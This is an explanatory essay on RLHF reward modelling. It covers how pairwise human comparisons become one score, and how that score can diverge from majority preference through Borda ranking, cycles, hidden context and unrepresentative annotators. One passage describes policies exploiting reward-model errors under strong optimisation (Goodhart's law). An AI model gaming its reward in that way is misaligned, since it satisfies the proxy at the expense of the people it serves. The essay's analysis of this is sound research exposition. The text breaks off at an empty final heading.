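# Whether reward models trained on pairwise human feedback represent what the majority wants

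## How pairwise comparisons become a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Suppose someone types "My sister wants to put her savings into a café. Should I tell her I think it will fail?" and the model produces two responses. The blunt one says yes and explains how to tell her. The gentle one suggests asking about her plan first. A developer shows both to 100 annotators, who each choose the response they think is better. Sixty pick the gentle response and forty pick the blunt one. The annotators all understood what they read, but they want different things from an adviser.

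RLHF turns verdicts like these into a single score for each response, then trains the model to produce responses with high scores. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, says a high score means that "the majority of people think the response is good". Whether this common interpretation is correct depends on how the score is calculated from the sixty-forty split.

The method is older than chatbots. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traces it to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics, then trained a reward predictor on their answers. The method has been more influential in language, because no fixed metric captures whether advice is good.

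### Fitting the score

A developer samples responses to a prompt, shows an annotator two of them, and records which one the annotator prefers. Comparisons have an advantage over marks out of ten because people assign numbers inconsistently. Given a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is written $P_x(y \succ y')$. In the café case, the annotators' choices put this probability at 0.6 for the gentle response.

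The reward model is a learned function $r(x,y)$, usually a language model itself, that gives each response to each prompt one number. To connect numbers with verdicts, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952:

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. To match a 60–40 split, the gentle response needs a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

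Predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 100 to every score on a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot show that people think a response is *good*. If both responses are poor, the less poor one gets the higher score. The textbook gloss is already a little too strong, because comparisons can show at most that a response is better than the alternatives annotators saw.

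Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so as to minimise the logistic loss, summed over all recorded comparisons, where $y^+$ is the winner of a comparison and $y^-$ the loser:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))\big)\Big)$$

Each term is small when the winner's score is well ahead and grows steadily as the loser's score rises above it. Minimising the sum makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. For the 100 café verdicts, a lead of zero gives a total loss of about 69.3, and a lead of 0.41 gives the minimum, 67.3. A lead of 2 gives 92.7, because each of the 40 dissenting verdicts then adds more than 2 to the loss. The minority's verdicts therefore affect the scores at this stage by keeping the lead smaller than it would otherwise be.

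*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the mathematics of collective decisions to AI training, reports that many prominent deployments reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting the reward model. The fit then treats a 60–40 split the same as a 95–5 split.

The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that odds multiply. If the gentle response beats the blunt one by 3 to 2, and the blunt one beats a refusal to answer by 2 to 1, then the gentle response must beat the refusal by 3 to 1. Real people's votes may not follow this pattern, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises the assumption as a strong restriction on possible preferences.

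*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the standard formulation, which assumes a fixed but unknown human-preference reward for every prompt and response. This treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise in measuring that reward. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people hold different values, the same calculation combines their preferences rather than estimating something that already existed. That makes it closer to an election than to a measurement, but one held under a rule that nobody has voted on.

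The reward model then has to generalise, because any dataset covers only a tiny fraction of possible text. Halpern and colleagues identify three kinds of generalisation: to responses that annotators didn't compare, to prompts outside the dataset, and to people who gave no feedback.

### Training the model on the score

The language model now comes back in as a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage of training. Developers look for the policy that does best on

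$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $D$ for the distribution of prompts used in training. The first term inside the brackets is the average score of the responses the policy produces. The second is a penalty for leaving the base policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become; it is zero when the two policies agree. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation strength. A small $\beta$ makes the penalty heavy and keeps the model near its starting point, while a large one makes departures cheap. (Papers on direct preference optimisation, described below, usually give the letter $\beta$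 to the weight of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of $\beta$ here.)

This problem has an exact solution, if one imagines a model flexible enough to reach it:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Each response's new probability is its base probability multiplied by $e$ raised to the power of $\beta$ times its score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the base policy gives only the blunt and the gentle café responses, each half the time. With the fitted lead of 0.41, $\beta = 1$ yields the gentle response 60% of the time, which happens to match the annotators' split. At $\beta = 5$ it appears 88% of the time, and at $\beta = 10$, 98%. The model then rarely gives the blunt response that forty annotators preferred, although the score recorded their share exactly.

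Actual training only approximates this solution. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, generates responses, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps. Some developers then collect fresh comparisons on the improved model and refit the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses the closed form to express the score through the ratio $\pi / \pi_{\text{base}}$, and puts that expression straight into the logistic loss. This removes the separate reward model, but the policy's probabilities still imply a single score, so doubts about what that score represents apply to DPO as well.

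### Majorities and cycles

The pairwise majority prefers one response to another if more than half of the population does when comparing only those two. With three or more responses, the natural extension of "what the majority wants" is the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others in one-on-one comparisons.

There may not be one. Let response A be the blunt answer, B the gentle one, and C a neutral list of considerations on both sides. Three people rank them:

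| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Suppose Ana ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form what is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. When everyone has a strict ranking, such a cycle requires at least three people and three options.

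No set of scores can match this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If a developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to these people's preferences anyway, with every pair compared equally often, the three scores must be equal by symmetry. The fitted model then predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, when the true split is 67–33. Equal scores cancel out of the closed form for the optimal policy, so the optimal policy is just the base policy, unchanged by the feedback.

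### Four places where the score can part from what the majority values

A preference cycle is only one reason the score can be wrong, and it is easy to blame cycles for failures that arise elsewhere in the pipeline.

The first gap is between what an annotator values and what they choose. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, treats this as the "inversion problem", in which inferring preferences from behaviour is unreliable because habit, fatigue, context or strategy can also shape behaviour. For example, doctors' prescribing changes over the day as they tire, so a system trained on their late-afternoon decisions would learn the effects of fatigue as if they were medical judgement. Fatigue affects an annotator's two-hundredth comparison of a shift in much the same way.

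The annotators may also differ from the population. In the formulas, $P_x$ refers to everyone whose preferences are supposed to count, but the data come from a small group that a developer or its contractor recruited. If the annotators split 60–40 on the café question but the public split 45–55, a reward model that fit the annotators perfectly would give the higher score to the answer that only a minority of the public prefers.

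Combining many judgements into one score is another way a reward model can depart from what the majority wants, whether or not majority preferences form a cycle. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking can differ from the majority's preference on a particular pair.

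The last step is to optimise a policy against the score. In the café example, a modest lead becomes near-certainty at high $\beta$. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same exponential magnifies mistakes, so an error too small to notice in the reward model can shift a lot of probability in the policy. Goodhart's law says that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. A reward model that predicts people's choices well on ordinary responses may therefore fail on the unusual ones that strong optimisation produces.

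These gaps call for different remedies. More careful annotators do nothing about a cycle, and a better voting rule cannot correct an unrepresentative sample.

### What human comparisons do in training now

Human comparisons supplied the whole reward in the original pipeline, but by 2026 they are one source among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics as the three kinds of reward in current use. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. With rubrics, another language model marks a response against explicit criteria, and the marks add up to a score.

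Technical reports on openly released models show how these fit together. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning begins with a primary stage of automatically checked tasks, followed by software engineering and then a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction-following, robustness and the quality of interaction. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar division, with rule-based checkers and model-based verifiers for logic, code and science, and a reward model trained on curated preference pairs for tasks that have no checkable answer. Human comparisons are therefore used more narrowly than before, to judge open-ended quality. The café question calls for this kind of judgment, on which people are most likely to disagree for good reasons.

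The human judgements used to train a reward model were often collected for other projects. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused existing preference collections, including votes from a public chatbot-comparison site, and added synthetic safety data. Its reward model is a language model that compares every pair of the policy's responses, and the results are then aggregated into scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new labels. It trained against a reward model that others had published, and it states that this is what it means by "RLHF". In such a case, the people whose preferences shape the model may never have seen any of its responses.

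The leading closed developers disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training as aimed at the values in a written constitution, and adds that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not specify whether people or models expressed the preferences. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers human-generated text, synthetic data, user interactions and material that vendors and experienced professionals created, but has no entry for preference comparisons. The EU form concerns data sources more than training methods, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using preference comparisons.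 None of these documents states how much weight human comparisons have relative to everything else.

Written principles do not solve the problem of combining preferences. Halpern and colleagues observe that someone has to aggregate principles to produce a constitution, and that someone still has to use discretion when two principles conflict.

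## The case that one learned score is good enough

The usual defence of a reward model is that it estimates a judgement nearly everyone shares about which responses are good. On this account, each annotator's verdict is a noisy measure of that judgement, and fitting a score to enough verdicts averages the noise away. A 60–40 split like the one over the café would usually come from people who hurried, misread the question or found the two responses too close to call.

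Researchers often build this assumption into their experiments. *ABC-Align* (2026) generates its synthetic preference data from one true reward function, so all the simulated annotators want the same thing. Each verdict goes to the response with the higher true reward after a random error is added. The error is large enough to make roughly 30% of pairs ambiguous, which the paper presents as a realistic level of annotator disagreement.

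Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, state the assumption outright. They suppose that every pair has a "noise-free preference", the verdict that would emerge without annotation errors, and that each recorded verdict is a possibly corrupted copy of it. The idea comes from a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene for inferring true labels from unreliable annotators. The method alternates between two steps. It first computes how likely each verdict is to be correct:

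$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Here $p$ is the current language model's probability that the annotator's choice is the noise-free one, and $\eta$ is the annotator's estimated reliability. The method then retrains the model with these weights and resets each annotator's reliability to the average weight of their verdicts. Suppose the model is 90% confident in the gentle café response, and an annotator with reliability 0.8 picks the blunt one. The weight is about 0.31, so training counts the verdict as 31% for the blunt response and 69% for the gentle one.

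Cao and colleagues report gains of up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. This is good evidence that the weighting helps a model write responses that this judge prefers, but weaker evidence about why annotators disagree, because the formula treats someone who consistently values candour the same as someone who clicks carelessly. Cao and colleagues also cite earlier work's figure that 20% to 40% of preference pairs may be "corrupted or inconsistent", which has the same ambiguity.

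Another argument for a score is practical. During training, the policy writes text that no annotator has seen, so a table of past votes has no entry for it. A reward model can score any text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual construction, a language model with an added output layer that turns its representation of the final token into one number. Ranking 64 candidate responses with such a model takes only 64 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 2,016 comparisons.

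Developers can test a reward model by checking whether people like the language model it helped to train, which is arguably what developers care about. This doesn't require them to decide what disagreement means. For its *preference proxy evaluations*, LMArena, which runs a public chatbot-voting site, used different reward models to tune copies of one language model, then entered the copies in blind comparisons that drew 12,190 votes. However, LMArena summarised the votes as Bradley–Terry scores, so the final ranking would not show a majority cycle among the tuned models.

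### When the top score is the majority's choice

If the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the population, the link between scores and majorities takes two lines to prove. For any two responses,

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(x,y) > r(x,y').$$

A response that scores higher than every other therefore beats every other in a majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

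The assumption therefore rules out majority cycles. The same conclusion holds if we replace the logistic curve with any symmetric curve that rises with the difference in score and equals one half at zero. If every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit would still rank the responses correctly, because the better response would do better against every opponent. So the estimation view allows annotators to disagree, as long as one score per response can account for how they split on each pair.

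### A guarantee for the labels

Real preferences may not fit any single score. When they don't, a reward model fitted to a population's vote shares can miss the Condorcet winner because it ranks responses by Borda score. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF performs so well if it can fail such a basic test, and they attribute its success to how developers collect labels.

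Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of distinct responses to a prompt, so every pair's recorded split is 100–0. Different people may judge different pairs, and the verdicts may form a cycle. They show that standard reward modelling then respects the pairwise majorities in the data. If the verdicts form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it, and if one response wins all its comparisons, it gets the top score.

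The proof depends on a property of the logistic loss. With a free choice of score for each response, the minimum satisfies

$$\sum_{k \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_k) = w_i \quad \text{for every response } i,$$

where $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that response $i$ won. The left-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict, and it is larger for a response with a higher score. Sorting by score is therefore the same as sorting by recorded wins, and a response that beat all its rivals comes first. (Strictly, no finite score satisfies the equation for an unbeaten response, because each predicted probability stays below one. Its score would rise forever. A small penalty on large scores stops this and leaves the order unchanged.)

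Developers who collect several labels per pair can get the same behaviour by replacing them with one majority label. The number $w_i$ then counts majority contests won, and ranking by that number is the Copeland rule from voting theory. Suppose five annotators compare a long answer, a clear short answer and a clumsy short answer:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
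| Three | Long | Clear short | Clumsy short |
| Two | Clear short | Clumsy short | Long |

The long answer wins both its contests by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner and the Copeland rule ranks it first. A fit to all fifteen individual verdicts ranks the clear short answer first, because it wins seven of them and the long answer wins six. Xiao and colleagues prove that when every annotator has a complete ranking, fitting to majority labels always ranks a Condorcet winner first and respects unanimity.

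Majority labelling discards the size of each majority, and it is this loss of information that secures the Condorcet winner.

Xiao and colleagues call standard RLHF's agreement with majorities in practice "largely incidental", because it depends on developers not wanting to pay for a second label, and they acknowledge that their modified method needs far more annotators and data. The assumption also requires a label for every pair. They cite OpenAI's 2022 work, in which each annotator received between four and nine responses to rank. This produces a label for every pair, but if one person supplies the whole ranking, the theorem implies only that the reward model recovers that person's ranking.

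### From the labels to the population

The theorem concerns the majority of the labels collected, and when each pair has only one label, that majority is one person's opinion. If the population splits 60–40 and the annotator is a random member of it, the label matches the population's majority 60% of the time. The majority label of a five-person panel matches it about 68% of the time, and that of a 25-person panel about 85%. Larger majorities are easier to detect, so at 80–20 a five-person panel matches 94% of the time, while at 55–45 even a 25-person panel matches only 69% of the time. These figures assume that the annotators are a random sample of the population, which they usually aren't.

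Errors on separate pairs can also create cycles that don't exist in the population. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so there is no cycle. But if a different random person labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle 24% of the time, and A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time. With a 25-person panel on each pair, a false cycle still appears about 13% of the time.

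A reward model can reduce this noise because it learns from thousands of prompts at once. If it can't memorise each pair, it has to find patterns, such as how often people prefer a gentle answer to a blunt one, and those patterns can recover the 60–40 split from single labels. But the model is then fitting vote shares again. The guarantee about the very noisy sample of single labels no longer applies, because its proof needed every split to be 100–0.

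Majority labels from large panels avoid this problem because they are still nearly unanimous when pooled. Small panels only partly avoid it. With five people per panel, pooled majority labels would turn a 60–40 split into roughly 68–32.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the view that annotator disagreement is noise by examining the individual judgements behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. This kind of disagreement wasn't visible in earlier public datasets because they used one annotator or released only aggregated labels. The original HelpSteer2 release had also excluded examples with high disagreement.

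After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these disagreements and assigned each one or more causes. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests played a part in 20% and 22%, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of disagreements to influences such as length, complexity and different readings of an unclear prompt.

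The samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. They agreed moderately on the classification (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even so, errors would have to be several times more common than they found for noise to explain most of these disagreements. Most of the disputes they found were about style, so the results are weaker evidence about moral or political conflict.

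Zhang and colleagues next trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the two datasets, once with the majority label for each pair and once with every individual label. They measured how confident each model was in the response it favoured, where 0.5 would mean no preference. These are the averages on held-out MultiPref pairs:

| How annotators judged the pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
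|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The reward models treated pairs that annotators disagreed on much more like pairs with unanimous agreement than like ties. If annotators disagreed because the responses were close in quality, the models should have treated these pairs like ties. The models were most confident when some annotators thought one response was *significantly* better and others thought the same of the other.

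Training on every label lowered the model's confidence on all pairs without teaching it which ones were controversial. When Zhang and colleagues used small score differences to pick out contested pairs, both kinds of model did slightly worse than chance. Bradley–Terry training can learn the split for an isolated pair, as in the café example, but here the model failed to generalise and couldn't tell which pairs were controversial in new text. Reward models that predicted a spread of opinion as well as an average did better at this, with about the same accuracy.

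### Majority labels and raw labels compared

Zhang and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between reward models trained on majority labels and those trained on every label. On MultiPref, the majority-trained models predicted individual verdicts correctly 66.3% of the time, against 64.8% for the others, and the gap on HelpSteer2 was half a percentage point.

In a broader comparison, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*) trained Bradley–Terry models on either the majority label or the share of votes for each response. Training on vote shares is equivalent to training on the raw labels with every pair weighted equally. Three of the four datasets contained human judgements, and the fourth used ten existing reward models as annotators.

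Neither majority labels nor vote shares were consistently more accurate. When Fang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, it scored 75.9% with majority labels and 71.7% with vote shares on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. With an 8-billion-parameter model, vote shares scored higher, at 72.6% to 69.0%. Majority labels often made the predicted probabilities less reliable, although they sometimes made them more reliable on HelpSteer2. In a reinforcement learning experiment with reward models trained on MultiPref, the policy trained on the majority-label score deteriorated sooner, but this was measured using a separate reward model. Fang and colleagues also discarded the most evenly divided pairs, those with tied votes.

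These experiments show that majority labelling has no reliable advantage in accuracy to offset the information it discards. They don't test the Copeland result, because each prompt in the human datasets has only two responses, and vote shares and majority labels then pick the same winner. The choice of voting rule matters only when there are at least three responses.

Vote shares, or "soft labels", preserve legitimate disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a survey of social choice and AI. But *ResponseRank* (2025) put annotators' level of agreement directly into the Bradley–Terry loss and found soft labels difficult to use effectively.

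### How the estimation view can respond

A defender of the single score can accept that annotators want different things, but argue that some disagreements would disappear if the prompt contained more information. The score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt, so the blunt response can score higher if the person asking about the café adds "be honest, I can take it". About a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved an ambiguous request. Following the majority by default may also be a reasonable compromise in disputes about length or formatting, since the user can ask for something shorter.

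The more general reply is that "noise" can mean differences in taste as well as error. Fang and colleagues give the standard derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a response's appeal is its score plus a random term. That term could equally represent a lapse of attention or one person's taste. The formula can therefore describe a population with real differences of opinion, and the two-line proof still applies.

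This works only if the random terms for different responses are independent, and the tastes that Zhang and colleagues found probably aren't. Someone who dislikes one long answer is likely to dislike the next. In the example with five annotators, the two who prefer short answers vote against the long one in both its comparisons. Because of that shared taste, the fit to individual verdicts ranks the majority's choice second. Length was also the most common source of disagreement in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied.

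## The case that reward learning is a vote counted by the Borda rule

Critics of the estimation view treat reward modelling as an election. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, have shown that under ideal conditions the voting rule in this election is the Borda count.

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this count in the 18th century. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. An option gets one point for each option the voter ranks below it, so its total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all voters. Dividing that total by the number of comparisons the option is in gives its Borda score.

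### Why the fit reproduces the Borda ranking

Take one prompt with $m$ candidate responses, and let $p_{ik}$ be the share of the population that prefers response $i$ to response $k$. Suppose the developer knows these shares, gives every pair equal weight and can assign any score to any response. The logistic loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{i<k}\Big[p_{ik}\log\sigma(r_i-r_k) + p_{ki}\log\sigma(r_k-r_i)\Big].$$

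The slope of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and $p_{ki}$ is $1-p_{ik}$. Differentiating with respect to one response's score therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{k\neq i}\big[\sigma(r_i-r_k) - p_{ik}\big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{k\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_k) \;=\; \sum_{k\neq i}p_{ik} \;=\; (m-1)\,B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is the Borda score of response $i$. This is the equation behind Xiao and colleagues' guarantee for single labels, with vote shares in place of wins. The fitted model gets each response's average win rate exactly right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong.

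The ranking follows from one more step. Adding $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides lets the sum on the left run over all responses, including $i$ itself. The left-hand side is then $f(r_i)$, where

$$f(t)=\sum_{k}\sigma(t-r_k).$$

The function $f$ is the same for every response and always rises with $t$, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

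Parts of this argument are much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the balancing equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that one set of scores had generated the results. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda voting in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites it as a known result.

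The proof requires the true vote shares, which would take unlimited comparisons to learn. It also requires that each response's score can be set independently, which a neural network can't do because all its scores depend on the same parameters.

The theorem also depends on how the developer chooses pairs. If the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from the same source, the theorem still holds, but each rival counts in proportion to how often the source produces it. If the developer picks pairs another way, each response can have its own version of $f$, and the last step of the proof then fails.

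When a prompt has only two responses, the theorem gives the same result as a majority vote. It becomes relevant when a reward model generalises across prompts. The model may learn from one prompt that people prefer gentle answers to blunt ones and from another that they prefer blunt answers to refusals, and it has to place all three on one scale. The theorem is a good guide to that scale in the ideal case, but it doesn't show how closely a trained network follows it.

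### Five people and three colours

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the difference between Borda and the majority with five people who are choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. (The annotators who disagreed about long and short answers in the earlier example had the same pattern of preferences, with blue as the long answer.)

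Blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. It is also the first choice of three of the five people. Everyone prefers red to green, so the majority order is blue, red, green. The Borda scores give a different order, with red at 0.7, blue at 0.6 and green at 0.2.

No set of scores can match these votes. Blue leads both red and green by 60 to 40, which would require red and green to have equal scores, but all five people prefer red to green. The fit has to compromise. Solving the balancing equations, with the scores shifted so that they sum to zero, gives about 0.62 for red, 0.31 for blue and −0.93 for green. These scores imply the following predictions:

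| Comparison | People who prefer the first colour | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model's two predicted win rates for red average 70%, which matches the true average, but only by understating how often red beats green and overstating how often red beats blue. It therefore predicts that a majority prefers red to blue when the majority actually prefers blue, and more data from the same people would not correct this.

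If the developer leaves green out, the same five people give blue a lead of 0.41 over red, even though none of them has changed their mind about those two. The effect of including green depends on how often it is sampled. If red and blue are equally common among the sampled responses, red comes first only when green makes up more than a fifth of the sample. How often the model generates one response can therefore decide how two others rank. Near-duplicate responses, which a later section covers, make this worse.

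The reward model ranks the clear majority favourite second, even though each individual's preferences are consistent. Arguments against a single score often rely mainly on majority cycles, but this failure can occur without one.

A Condorcet winner takes more than half the vote against every rival, so its Borda score is above one half when every pair has equal weight. The average Borda score of all the candidates is always one half. An ideal fit can therefore rank a Condorcet winner below some rivals but never last, and a response that loses to every rival can never come first.

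### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat differences between annotators as one case of a wider problem they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a verdict but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes the annotator's identity, lapses of attention, the instructions the annotator was following, and circumstances known to the annotator but not given to the model. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response has to combine verdicts across all of these, and the Borda theorem describes how.

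Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather read something else. The reward model then gives grant information a low score, although the other 20% care far more about seeing it than the majority care about avoiding it. Here the score follows the majority, so the example counts against majority preference as a target as well as against Borda.

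Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a synthetic test with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the population valued each option from 0.8 upwards at twice its number and the other half valued it at nothing, so its average value was still its own number. The learned scores followed the Borda scores closely and departed from the average values. An option just below 0.8 has a Borda score of about 0.9, while one just above 0.8 has almost the same average value but a Borda score of about 0.45.

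Their remedy, distributional preference learning, is to have the reward model output a spread of scores for each response. In one version the model produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and training treats each verdict as a comparison between one random draw for each response:

$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger $s$ pulls the prediction towards 50–50, which suits responses that people disagree about. Another version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The researchers use either version to calculate $r^2$, the proportion of variation in scores that the prompt and response explain. The remaining proportion is their estimate of the effect of hidden context.

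They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons mark the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When a developer mixes the two sets, the labelling instruction becomes hidden context. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the ten-score version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

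The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts that people had written to get around a chatbot's safety training. They also measured how often each model agreed with human annotators about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
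| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread didn't help by itself. When the researchers ranked responses by mean score, both new models chose the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement came from ranking by the 1st percentile, which marks down any response with a wide spread. This is in effect a different voting rule that gives most weight to the judgements least favourable to a response. It makes sense when those judgements are about harm, but it would also penalise a useful answer that some people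 dislike for its tone.

The conflict in this experiment was also partly artificial. In the original dataset, the prompts for the two instructions were so different that a reward model could identify the instruction from the prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the original annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time. The results are good evidence that the method can detect a planted conflict, but they don't show how much hidden context ordinary preference data contain.

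### Reasons to misreport

Voters can sometimes gain by lying under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive if a reward model applies the same rule. In the colour example, red has seven pairwise wins and blue has six. If two of blue's three supporters lie only about red and green, claiming to prefer green, then red drops to five wins, green rises to four, and blue comes first with six. In a vote between just two options, voting against one's own preference can never help.

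Dai and Fleisig's *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) treats false verdicts by annotators as a less pressing concern in RLHF than false votes in elections. The number of possible responses is huge, and the result is a scoring function rather than a single winner, so an individual annotator can hardly predict what effect a false verdict will have. The paper also cites a result from classification, in which about 10% of the evaluators had to coordinate to change a model's output substantially.

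Their argument is convincing for a large workforce of paid annotators who see randomly chosen pairs and have no stake in the outcome. It is weaker for votes from a public website, where organised participants can choose what to ask. It is also weaker for small teams, since 10% of 40 annotators is only four people.

Some researchers are designing rules that remove the incentive to lie about preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a family of such rules, which settle each query by a separate vote. A key example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly drawn person. Nobody gains by lying under that rule, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then it decides the outcome.

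### What Arrow's theorem implies for RLHF

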